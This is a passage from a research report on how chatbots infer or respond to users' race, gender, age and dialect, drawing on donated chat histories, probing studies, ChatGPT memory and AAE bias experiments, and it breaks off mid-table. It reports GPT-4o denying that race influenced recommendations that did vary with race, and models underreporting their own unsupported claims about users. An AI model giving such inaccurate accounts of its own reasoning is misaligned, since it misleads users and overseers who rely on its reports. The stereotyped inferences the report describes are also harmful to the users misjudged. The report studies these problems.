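| Nigeria | 17.6% | 43.4% | 7.6% |
| Pakistan | 18.1% | 39.9% | 7.2% |

Women and men were almost equally likely to provide this context when they disclosed something about their health. But women disclosed health information more often, so the context appeared in 10.6% of their conversations and 7.2% of men's. If a chatbot gave worse health advice whenever users stated such details, women would receive it about one and a half times as often per conversation as men, even if the advice was equally bad for both.

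The age differences are small and follow no clear pattern. The share labelled as demographic context rises to 52% for users aged 55 to 64, but that group has only eight people. The study had only one user over 64, who contributed five conversations, so it can't show whether older people state their age more often. It seems plausible that they do, since age matters more to their medical questions.

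A more important difference from the usual probe is that personal details in health questions can affect what good advice would be. A request for low-impact exercises that begins "As a 68-year-old retired woman" looks much like the explicit cue in an experiment, but the user has probably included her age because it affects which exercises are suitable. Probes such as the weight-loss question deliberately avoid cases where the answer depends on such details, whereas users seem to state their age and gender largely when they think it does.

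### Differences between countries

Zaman and Garimella's audit covers every topic, and its results vary by country. Location made up 19.1% of flagged messages from Nigerian users, compared with 12.0% in Pakistan, 11.3% in India and 6.6% in Brazil. Ethnicity and citizenship made up 5.2% in Nigeria, 2.8% in India, 2.4% in Pakistan and 0.7% in Brazil. Nigerian users also had the highest shares for age (2.2%) and gender (0.4%). Religion's share was highest in India, at 4.1%, and the share for work and education was highest in Pakistan, at 31.8%.

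These are again shares of flagged messages. Zaman and Garimella do not report what share of messages they flagged in each country, so these figures can't be converted to shares of all messages, as the overall ones can. Nigerians appear to mention ethnicity or citizenship about seven times as often as Brazilians, but the ratio across all messages would be less than four if the classifier had flagged 20% of Nigerian messages and 40% of Brazilian ones.

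Heavy users could also distort the comparison. The median user in the cohort of 1,057 wrote 427 messages, but a quarter wrote more than 1,200. Only 206 of the users were Nigerian, so a few heavy users with an unusual interest could noticeably raise a category's share for the whole country.

The Nigerian figure for ethnicity is also hard to interpret because the category includes citizenship. Someone who mentions being Igbo and someone who asks which visa a Nigerian citizen needs would both count. Neither is much like saying "I am Black" in an American test. People may have less reason to mention race in a country where nearly everyone is Black.

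None of the four countries is the United States, where most of the race probes in this field are set. Karnam and colleagues had 149 American participants but describe them by gender, age and subscription, not race. Neither set of donated histories therefore shows how often Black Americans tell a chatbot their race, or whether they do so more often than White Americans.

### Disclosure without a statement

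Users can also reveal their background by mentioning something associated with it. A student who asks for help with an essay for a class at Howard University has named a historically Black college, one of the US institutions founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black Americans. The student may be Black, and the chatbot may respond on that assumption, although these colleges admit students of every race. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models assigned users to demographic groups based on stereotypical content when the users had not stated any group.

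Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, compared such indirect disclosures with explicit ones. Their overt example is attending a historically Black college, and their ambiguous one is playing golf, which Americans associate more with White people. To find associations for their tests, they asked each model to list activities, clubs and so on stereotypical of each race, then removed any that appeared on the lists for several races or mentioned race outright.

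In February 2025, the researchers sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one kind of request, a high-school student gives a grade average and test score and asks for five colleges. In the other, a recent graduate gives a budget and asks for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests ended with "Keep in mind that I am Black", or the equivalent for White, Hispanic or Asian users. Others mentioned an activity or organisation associated with a racial group, or used features of a dialect. The rest gave no hint of race.

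To score the answers, they looked up the racial makeup of each recommended place in US government statistics. For a list of recommendations *R* and a racial group *g*, the score is

mean share(*R*, *g*) = (1/|*R*|) × Σ (people of group *g* in *r* ÷ all people in *r*),

where the sum runs over each recommendation *r* in the list. For a Black user, it is the average percentage of Black students or residents in the places the model suggested.

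| Cue in the request | GPT-4o, colleges | GPT-4o, neighbourhoods | Gemini 1.5 Pro, colleges | Gemini 1.5 Pro, neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| Dialect | 9.5% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 11.7% |
| Associated activity or organisation | 14.0% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Explicit statement | 27.6% | 34.1% | 29.5% | 44.6% |

Explicit statements had by far the largest effect, and the dialect features had almost none. Indirect mentions generally fell in between, but with GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model, they left the Black share of recommended colleges unchanged at about 11%.

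An average like this can hide what changed in the list. Suppose a model usually suggests five colleges, each with a student body that is 5% Black. Replacing one with a historically Black college that is 80% Black raises the average to 20%, while the other four suggestions stay the same. A student might welcome one such change but object if the model replaced the whole list.

The indirect cues are also less natural than they look. The models supplied the associations, so the test uses activities that they already link with race. This makes an effect easier to find, but it doesn't show how often Black users mention those activities. Naming a historically Black college, like having a distinctive name, may be a strong signal, but it is uncommon because most Black students attend other colleges. Requests for recommendations are not especially common either, making up an estimated 1% of queries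 in WildChat according to Kantharuban and colleagues.

### Whether users want the tailoring

When a chatbot recommends colleges, a difference between groups is not always a fault. A Black student who asks it to keep their race in mind would have reason to complain if their race made no difference. Kantharuban and colleagues regard this wording as a request for tailoring and would like models to use race in their answers. They don't regard a passing mention of a club or sport as such a request, and would like models to ignore race in that case.

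This distinction is reasonable, but it rests on the researchers' interpretation of the wording, because they did not ask users what they wanted. It also leaves the meaning of a bare "I am a Black woman" unclear. The phrase "keep in mind" makes it fairly clear that the user wants the answer to reflect what they said about themselves, but someone who mentions being a Black woman while describing a problem at work may want advice that reflects it or may only be telling the story.

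The case for tailoring is strongest when the default answer already suits one group better. GPT-4o recommended much the same colleges to White users whether or not they stated their race, with an average White share of 79.7% when they did and 77.6% when they didn't. Black, Hispanic and Asian users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their background as closely. A chatbot that ignored race would leave that difference in place.

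Housing provides the strongest argument against it. US lenders and officials long kept minority families out of many neighbourhoods, and a chatbot that sends Black users to Black neighbourhoods because of a hobby they mentioned would help preserve that segregation. Users would also have trouble noticing this. When the researchers asked "Did my race influence your recommendations?", GPT-4o often said no. In those cases, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users were still 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no hint of race.

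Users who want a model to consider their race may still not want the answers it gives. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, suggested so few different neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black that these contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. When users stated their race, the models' explanations also emphasised science and technology programmes for Asian students and agricultural programmes for Black students, though no one had asked for either. A student who wants a college with a large Black community can ask for that directly, so the answer need not depend on what else the model associates with being Black.

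## Attributes the system infers and stores

Users who never mention their race, gender or age may still get answers shaped by a guess about them. A model might be able to infer a user's gender when a researcher asks, yet never do so in ordinary use. It might contain an internal representation of the user's traits that hardly affects its answers. The company behind the chatbot might also save facts about users for later conversations, or run separate software to estimate their age. Researchers study these possibilities with different methods, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

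### Guessing from donated histories

Zaman and Garimella tested what a model can guess about users when asked. They took the chat histories of 1,057 of their donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and had Llama 3.3 find and remove messages in which users identified themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave the same model the remaining messages, told it that it was an expert demographic predictor, and asked for the user's country, gender and age bracket. The model had to explain its reasoning in two or three sentences before each answer.

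The researchers repeated this twenty times for each user and attribute, starting with the earliest 5% of the history and adding another 5% each time. The scores below are for complete histories.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

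The measure is the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of people given a label who really belong to that group, with recall, the share of the group who get the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The F1 for men was 0.84. The weighted F1 for gender is 0.76, because it averages the groups in proportion to their size and there were nearly twice as many men as women.

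Llama's advantage over the simpler methods was large for country, moderate for gender and very small for age. The country score is less surprising than it looks because Brazil is the only Portuguese-speaking country of the four, so the language of a message is almost enough to identify the user's country. Grammatical gender may similarly explain some of the gender score, since it remains after statements of gender are removed. For example, a Brazilian woman who thanks the chatbot with *obrigada* instead of *obrigado* reveals her gender without stating it.

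The model often needed little text to guess a user's gender. Among users whose gender it guessed correctly and kept guessing correctly as it saw more, it typically needed 5% of the history for men and 20% for women. For the median user, 5% is about 21 messages. The lower figure for men may partly reflect a default assumption that users are men, which would make the model right about men from the start.

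For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories and answers to a longer survey. Llama's guesses from the ChatGPT histories scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. Its guesses from search histories scored higher for religion and income but lower for education and voting preference. Gender scored 0.88, but 174 of the 212 donors were men, and always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74. The survey also asked about caste, but the researchers decided not to test whether Llama could infer it because they did not want to legitimise caste profiling by software.

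### Whom the model misidentifies

The errors are very uneven, which the overall scores don't show. Zaman and Garimella report that the model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. The other counts in this table are approximate, calculated from the precision and recall they give.

| | Labelled as women | Labelled as men |
|---|---|---|
| 360 women | 180 | 165 |
| 697 men | 57 | 620 |

Each row is missing a few people, apparently because the model gave no usable answer for them. Women make up 34% of the donors, but only 22% of donors got the label "woman", and about a quarter of those were men.

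Suppose a chatbot relied on these labels and suggested salaries $1,000 lower to everyone labeled as a woman. About 50% of women and 8% of men would get the lower figure, so the average gap between actual women and men would be about $420. A probe that makes the user's gender obvious would measure the full $1,000. That is the correct effect of being labeled as a woman, but it is more than twice the gap between actual women and men. The probe would also miss the men who get the lower figure.

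The errors for country were just as lopsided. The model correctly placed 95% of Indian users, 81% of Brazilians and 75% of Nigerians, but only 53% of Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. Those guesses can't account for all of the roughly 200 users it misplaced. Its precision for India implies that it also placed about 60 people from the other three countries there. Many of these could be Pakistanis, since everyday Hindi and Urdu are very similar, especially when typed in Latin letters.

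Recall for age fell steadily as users got older, from 69% (ages 18 to 24) to 35% (ages 35 to 44). The model did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

To find out why, the researchers read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 for each attribute. They found four recurring assumptions:

- People who ask about technical subjects are men. Questions about Linux, software engineering or finance regularly led the model to guess that the user was male.
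- People with advanced technical skills live in the West. The model cited such skills when it placed Nigerian and Pakistani professionals in the United States or Britain.
- People who write fluent English are American, unless they use local slang or mention a local currency.
- People with up-to-date interests are young. Users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software ended up in a younger bracket.

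A model's explanation of its answer does not always give the real cause. Kantharuban and colleagues found that GPT-4o often denied using race in recommendations that clearly varied with it. But the pattern of errors fits these explanations fairly well. The model misplaced Brazilians, who write in a language that rules out the assumption about English, much less often than Pakistanis.

Even an accurate generalisation can produce errors like these, so better statistics would not eliminate them. If 80% of the people who ask a chatbot about Linux are men, a system that always guesses "man" will be right 80% of the time but wrong about every woman who asks.

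The women whom the model correctly identifies are therefore more likely to be those whose conversations fit the patterns the model associates with women, and they are not typical of women in general. This is a problem for studying bias in public chat logs, where users' gender is usually unknown. A researcher who used a model to fill in the missing genders would be comparing stereotypically feminine conversations with all the rest, and some of the difference in the answers would be due to the topics.

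Misidentified users may avoid bias against their own group, but they can still get unsuitable answers. For example, a chatbot that misidentifies a Pakistani developer as American might give them tax advice that doesn't apply in Pakistan.

### Impressions inside the model

The experiment with donated histories shows what a model can guess when it has to. The instructions allowed only "male" or "female" for gender, with no option to say that the history was unclear. A chatbot helping someone fix a spreadsheet has no such instruction and might not guess at all.

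*Reading Between the Prompts* examined the internal workings of three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) for guesses about the user that nobody had asked for. It used 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which a simulated user says hello, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asks for advice six times, mostly about food, drinks and hobbies. The items they ask about are neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching films, and match a stereotype in others, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

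The researchers read the models' internal state with linear classifiers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The classifier gives every group *g* a score,

*s*(*g*) = *w*(*g*) · *h* + *b*(*g*),

and picks the group with the highest one. It learns the weights *w* and the constants *b* from introductions in which users state their group or say nothing about it, so it can also answer "no information". Specialists call this method probing, but it has nothing to do with the probes described earlier.

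To take a reading, the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation, or the equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the numbers at that point. They then removed the words so they could not influence later turns. As a second measure, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each group's name as the next word.

When users had stated nothing about their identity and talked about neutral items, the classifiers for OLMo and Llama mostly output "no information" for gender, race and class. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian interests, Gemma's classifier predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. Llama's rate rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes about women, men, teenagers and Hispanic people also had significant effects on both models.

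The models rarely stated such a guess, naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to "What is my race?" and similar questions. Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and the model wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a chatbot what it has guessed about a user is therefore a poor way to find out whether a guess affects its answers.

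The internal readings may show an impression that forms only when the added sentence prompts the model to complete a guess about the user. The classifiers for Llama and Gemma also tended to pick "child" for age even in neutral conversations, perhaps because the template questions are so simple. The festival story is better evidence that an impression can affect an answer, although it too came from a question about the user's background, which the model could hardly answer without assuming something.

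The conversations also contain six stereotypical items in a row with no neutral content, whereas real users mix their interests with requests about work, homework and broken appliances. The stereotypes are mostly American, and the models are much smaller than those behind popular chatbots. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a typical user's interests lead a model to guess their race or gender.

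### When interests contradict a stated identity

A chatbot should not have to guess a user's gender if he has said he is a man, even if he then talks about designing clothes. *Reading Between the Prompts* tested such conflicts by pairing a stated identity with interests associated with a different group.

The three models generally retained what users had told them when the later conversation was neutral, but did so less reliably when it contained stereotypes. When users said they were White or non-binary but had interests associated with another group, or whenever their interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, Gemma's classifier predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama was more robust, but its classifier still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

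Fewer of these errors affected the answers. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often in response to indirect questions, and only for gender, where such mentions rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. Even so, the result suggests that an explicit statement such as "I am a woman" may have less effect after several turns on topics that the model associates with men. Asking the test question straight after the statement would not reveal this.

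The researchers also tried a remedy based on the classifier weights. To push the model towards group *g*, they changed its internal numbers while it was writing an answer:

*h*′ = *h* + *N* × *w*(*g*),

where *N* sets the strength of the push. If *N* is too large, the answer degenerates into the name of the group and nothing else.

At a suitable strength, this worked well for users who had stated their identity. By the end of the conversation, the models ranked the stated group as most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. The method worked poorly for users who had stated nothing about their race or gender, as is true of most users. When the researchers pushed the models towards "no information", the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The method can therefore correct a wrong inference when the user's identity is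 known, but it can't stop the model from inferring one.

### What ChatGPT's memory stores

An impression inside the model normally lasts only as long as the conversation, but a note in ChatGPT's memory carries over to later ones.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,050 of these notes in data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, who had requested copies of their records under European privacy law. Users had asked for only 84 of the notes, or 4%, and the system had saved the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed "From now on, call me Sam". Still, the true share of requested notes would have to be many times higher to overturn the finding that the system saved most of them unasked.

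Zaman and Hoque found almost the same split in a much larger set of entries from the four countries in their health study. They searched 7,051 entries from 766 users for similar phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and classed 95.4% as automatic.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify personal data as European law defines it. They report that 28% of entries contained personal data and that the system had stored names for 63% of participants. They also report that names appeared in 41% of entries, but this must mean 41% of the entries with personal data, or about 11% of all entries, because names are personal data and only 28% of entries contained any.

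The figures for participants need a similar correction. Only 65 of the 80 participants had any memory entries, but the researchers report that 91% of participants had personal data in memory. That would be 73 of the 80, so the percentages must be shares of the 65. On that basis, ChatGPT had stored a name for about 41 people, or roughly half of the 80.

A stored name is thus a realistic cue for many users of memory, but a stored race is much less realistic. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts such as race, religion or health unless the user asked. Dash and her co-authors found that 7% of entries contained data in the specially protected categories of European law, which include all three. Health accounted for 61% of these, so about 56 of the 2,050 entries contained only some other protected fact, such as ethnicity, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation.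 The note in the weight-loss example that described the user as a Black male therefore imitates a kind of entry that ChatGPT seems to have rarely stored.

GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' only 74% of the time in a check of 100 entries, so all of these shares are approximate. Even so, about a third of the participants with memories had a health note, which suggests that the policy did not always work.

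Age, gender and occupation are not specially protected, and they appear in memory more often. Zaman and Hoque put 1,805 of their 7,051 entries (26%) in the category for these details when they give context to a health question. This figure is questionable because the classifier's labels seem inconsistent. It labeled 2,899 entries as containing health information but gave 5,760 the lowest risk score, which was meant for entries with no privacy risk. Those counts add up to more than 7,051, so at least 1,608 entries must have both labels. The classifier may have counted plain notes such as "User is a 24-year-old student" as health context. If so, the 26% overstates how much medical information ChatGPT stored but may be a fair estimate of how often it recorded basic demographics.

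Memory can carry a cue that a user gives once into many later conversations. Suppose someone has 75 conversations with ChatGPT, the median in that study, and mentions her age only in the tenth. She has typed her age in 1.3% of her conversations. If the system saves it and supplies it in every later conversation, the model has her age in 66 of the 75, or 88%. Counting only what people type can therefore greatly understate how often a model receives their age or gender.

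### How much of memory is inference

Most of these notes repeat what users said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with everything the user had written up to that point. It classified 77% of the notes as stating or paraphrasing the user's own words, 14% as following logically from them, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported.

The weaker entries often went slightly beyond what the user had said. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. When another asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT noted that the user wanted to improve their energy levels through diet. ChatGPT did not invent all of the entries that lacked support. In one case, it stored the name of a user who had asked for a cover letter, and the name probably came from an uploaded file that the judging model couldn't access.

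A note can also mislead once the user's circumstances change. Zaman and Hoque describe questions about a passing complaint that were saved as a lasting description, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". A demographic note such as "User is a student" could likewise be true when ChatGPT saves it but wrong two years later. The user may not know that the note exists. When the researchers tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always notify them that it had saved something.

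OpenAI has since replaced the memory system that both studies describe, which stored separate notes. In 2026 it announced "dreaming", in which a background process uses many conversations to keep a summary of the user up to date. Such a summary leaves more room for inference than a note written straight after a user's message, so a smaller share of entries may now merely repeat what the user said.

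### Invented details

Models invent far more about a user when they write freely than ChatGPT did in its notes. In one test, *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave twelve models three facts about an imaginary user, typically an occupation and a hobby or two, and then set them six tasks, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday present and describing the user's flat.

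A further model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted these into four categories. A claim could repeat the facts, extend them by one reasonable step, rely on a stereotype, or have no basis. The main score is the share of claims in the last two categories:

over-inference rate = (stereotyped + fabricated) ÷ all claims.

The rate averaged 42%, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For GPT-5.5 it was 38.5%. A person who labelled 400 claims without seeing Claude's answers agreed with them 90% of the time.

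On average, 31% of claims had no basis and another 10.5% relied on a stereotype about the user's occupation or demographic group. The over-inference rate was 45% for users who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who does yoga, and 37% for users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All twelve models showed this difference. Conventional facts seem to encourage a model to assume other details that fit a familiar type, and unusual facts seem to give it less basis for doing so.

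These rates depend heavily on the tasks. Nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts without making things up, so asking for such a description invites invention. Over-inference ranged from 27% to 59% across the tasks, and was lower for gifts, where the model could rely on the user's stated hobbies. A claim counted as over-inference even if it happened to be true of the imaginary user, because the model had no way of knowing it. The results don't show that a chatbot would act on its inventions when the same user later asked about a salary.

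That could happen if an invented attribute got into memory. In a small trial by Sun and colleagues, twelve models updated a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added inferred attributes at a steady rate, and some of the fastest almost never removed any. But the trial had only two imaginary users, and the researchers told the models to preserve earlier attributes. ChatGPT's real notes were much closer to what users had said.

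Asking a model to check its own claims is not a reliable safeguard. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% as unsupported. The models that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most, but this relationship is uncertain because only twelve models were tested.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI deliberately infers one demographic attribute, age, and changes ChatGPT accordingly. Since January 2026 it has been rolling out software that estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. According to the company's *Our approach to age prediction*, the software uses how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about.

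OpenAI's age-prediction software can class an account as a minor's even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth at signup, and the prediction can change later. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government identity document. In Italy, they may need both. OpenAI then stops predicting age for that account.

Being judged under 18 has more consequences now than when the software first appeared. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI launched a separate version of the chatbot in August 2026 and places everyone it believes to be under 18 in it by default. This version avoids romantic language, must not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, and reminds users more often to take breaks. It also reduces content such as graphic violence and extreme dieting advice.

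This difference between groups is intentional, unlike those in most bias tests, and few people would object to treating a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old differently when they ask about dieting. The difficulty is that the system sometimes puts users in the wrong age group. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With an estimated 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. These minors could have had access to the "adult mode" with erotic content that OpenAI had planned but postponed indefinitely.

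Age detection can also misclassify adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and who saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy. It gives no error rate, but even a low one would matter because most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the software catches 88 of them. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 900 adults, the teenage version will contain 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of its accounts will belong to adults.

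These errors also can't be expected to affect all users equally. If the software treats late-night use or certain interests as signs of youth, it will more often misclassify adults with those habits or interests. The model in the donated-history experiment made a similar mistake with older users who had modern interests, though OpenAI's software is a different system and has access to other information.

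Correctly predicting that a user is a teenager also doesn't guarantee that the product's protections will work. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on tests with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But testers on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert to the parent. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

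Ordinary probes can't reproduce an age that the system predicts from account use. A researcher who types "I'm 15" into a new conversation tests how the model responds to a stated age. A real 15-year-old may never state their age and still get the teenage version because of when and how they use the account, while another who does the same things at different hours may get the adult version. To test the effect of a predicted age, researchers need accounts with a history of use, and they need to know which version each account receives.

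## Dialect in what users type

A user's dialect reaches the model in their own words, without a stored note, a pasted document or software that estimates who the user is. People who type in dialect may reveal something about their background in any message, whatever the topic, while those who speak the dialect at home but type in standard English reveal much less. Tests of dialect bias apply to people who type in dialect, and nobody seems to know how many do.

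### The grammar of African American English

Some of AAE's rules express distinctions that SAE verbs don't. "She be running" means that she runs regularly, not that she is running now, according to *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, a University of Chicago news report on research by the linguist Sharese King and others.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) measures how often seven features of African American English (AAE) occur in 272 transcribed interviews with native speakers. The table shows four of these features, with their frequencies in a simpler form.

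| Feature | AAE example | SAE equivalent | About one sentence in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple negation | I don't never have no problems | I don't ever have any problems | 19 |
| No *is* or *are* | Your mama a weight-lifter | Your mama is a weight-lifter | 28 |
| Habitual *be* | He be doing too much | He is always doing too much | 340 |
| *Done* for a completed action | I done lost my wallet | I have lost my wallet | 870 |

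The best-known features are rare even among native speakers. The rates for all seven add up to about 10%, so roughly nine sentences in ten contained none of them. The weight-loss question that Tonneau and colleagues reworded to begin "I done had" uses the rarest feature in the table. These rates come from speech, but those in a collection of AAE tweets were broadly similar, with habitual *be* in about one sentence in 230.

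These figures are approximate. The software that found the features was 96% to 100% accurate on a small hand-checked sample, but even a 1% error rate would be more than three times the rate it measured for habitual *be*. The count also leaves out AAE vocabulary, spellings and other grammatical features.

Some Black Americans don't speak AAE, and some of its speakers aren't Black. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 estimate that 80% of African Americans speak it. The estimate includes anyone who uses AAE at all, however much they use it. Region, age and upbringing affect which features a speaker has, and the same speaker may use many with one listener and none with another, which linguists call code-switching. For example, a woman might text her cousin "he be late every day" and tell her manager "he is late every day".

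### The matched-guise experiment

Dialect became a standard cue in tests of language models largely because of *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Listeners in such studies attach racial stereotypes to speakers of African American English (AAE) even without being told the speakers' race.

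Instead of recordings, Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with an SAE translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective *x*, the score is

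*q*(*x*) = average over all pairs of log [*P*(*x* after the AAE text) ÷ *P*(*x* after the SAE text)].

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version of a tweet and 1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers also compared 2,000 AAE tweets with 2,000 SAE tweets on unrelated subjects. This comparison is less controlled but more realistic, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two comparisons gave similar results overall.

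The researchers tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words describing ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE, and among the five that participants chose for African Americans in 1933. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives when asked openly about African Americans, but their top adjectives for AAE texts were all negative.

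The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. They sentenced defendants guilty of first-degree murder to death rather than life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. The gap between dialects is informative because the paired texts differed only in dialect, but the rates have little meaning outside the experiment because no court works this way.

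The test's construct validity depends on whether the models were reacting to AAE or to any unusual English, so Hofmann and colleagues repeated it with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text adequately explained the results. Each of the eight AAE features they examined produced a stereotype on its own, and texts with more features produced stronger stereotypes. The effect should therefore be smaller for users whose writing has few AAE features than for those whose writing has many.

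### What newer models do

Larger models in that experiment processed AAE better, but their output was more prejudiced against it. Training on human feedback improved only the models' explicit statements about African Americans.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. For each trait, the effect size is

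*d* = mean of (SAE score − AAE score) ÷ standard deviation of those differences.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When the models saw one tweet at a time, they consistently rated the SAE versions more favourably, but the effects were mostly small to moderate. For being articulate, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while for determination it was below 0.2. The models therefore penalised the writing in the AAE tweets more than the writer's character. This is still unfair, because AAE has its own rules, but it is less severe than calling its speakers lazy.

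Showing the models both versions together widened the gap, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by an average of 52%. This setup resembles a system that ranks job applicants. A chatbot normally sees one user's messages at a time, so the smaller effects found when the versions were shown separately are more relevant to chatbot users. In the side-by-side test, telling the models which tweet was in AAE often widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the 2024 finding that models are more favorable when race is explicit, but their label named a dialect, whereas the earlier experiment named African Americans.

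In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models with 260 sentences and adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after African American English than after Standard American English. To estimate how much of this was noise, they replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these trivial differences.

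Some of the effects also don't look much like stereotypes. In the roommate test, AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely. Abdullah and Orji suggest that the effects are partly due to the models' unfamiliarity with some varieties, since the varieties that the models found hardest to predict also attracted the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But this is weak evidence, because the correlation can be reproduced from the averages for just four varieties of English.

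Models can also fail AAE speakers by correcting their dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and a choice of endings. Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six tended to prefer SAE endings even after an AAE opening. This could affect someone who asks a chatbot to finish a text message to a friend. Grammatical constructions such as multiple negation triggered the preference most strongly. Multiple negation was also the most common feature in the interviews that Dunlap and McCoy analysed, so the rarity of habitual *be* is no reason to dismiss dialect effects in general.

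None of these three studies tested the strongest current models. They had models judge or continue a text, so they didn't test what happens when someone asks for help in AAE. Kantharuban and colleagues did test such requests and found that dialect had almost no effect.

### Wrong answers to questions in dialect

A chatbot without stereotypes could still serve dialect speakers badly if it misunderstood them. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite thousands of test questions in six varieties of English, leaving the answer options unchanged. They report accuracy losses of "up to 20%", but only on questions that the model had answered correctly in Standard American English. The loss across all rewritten questions was much smaller.

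The table shows results for two of their three models on BoolQ, a set of real questions from Google users, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The last two columns give the share of answers that were correct in SAE but wrong in the other variety.

| Test and model | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Correct in Indian English | SAE successes lost in AAE | SAE successes lost in Indian English |
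|---|---|---|---|---|---|
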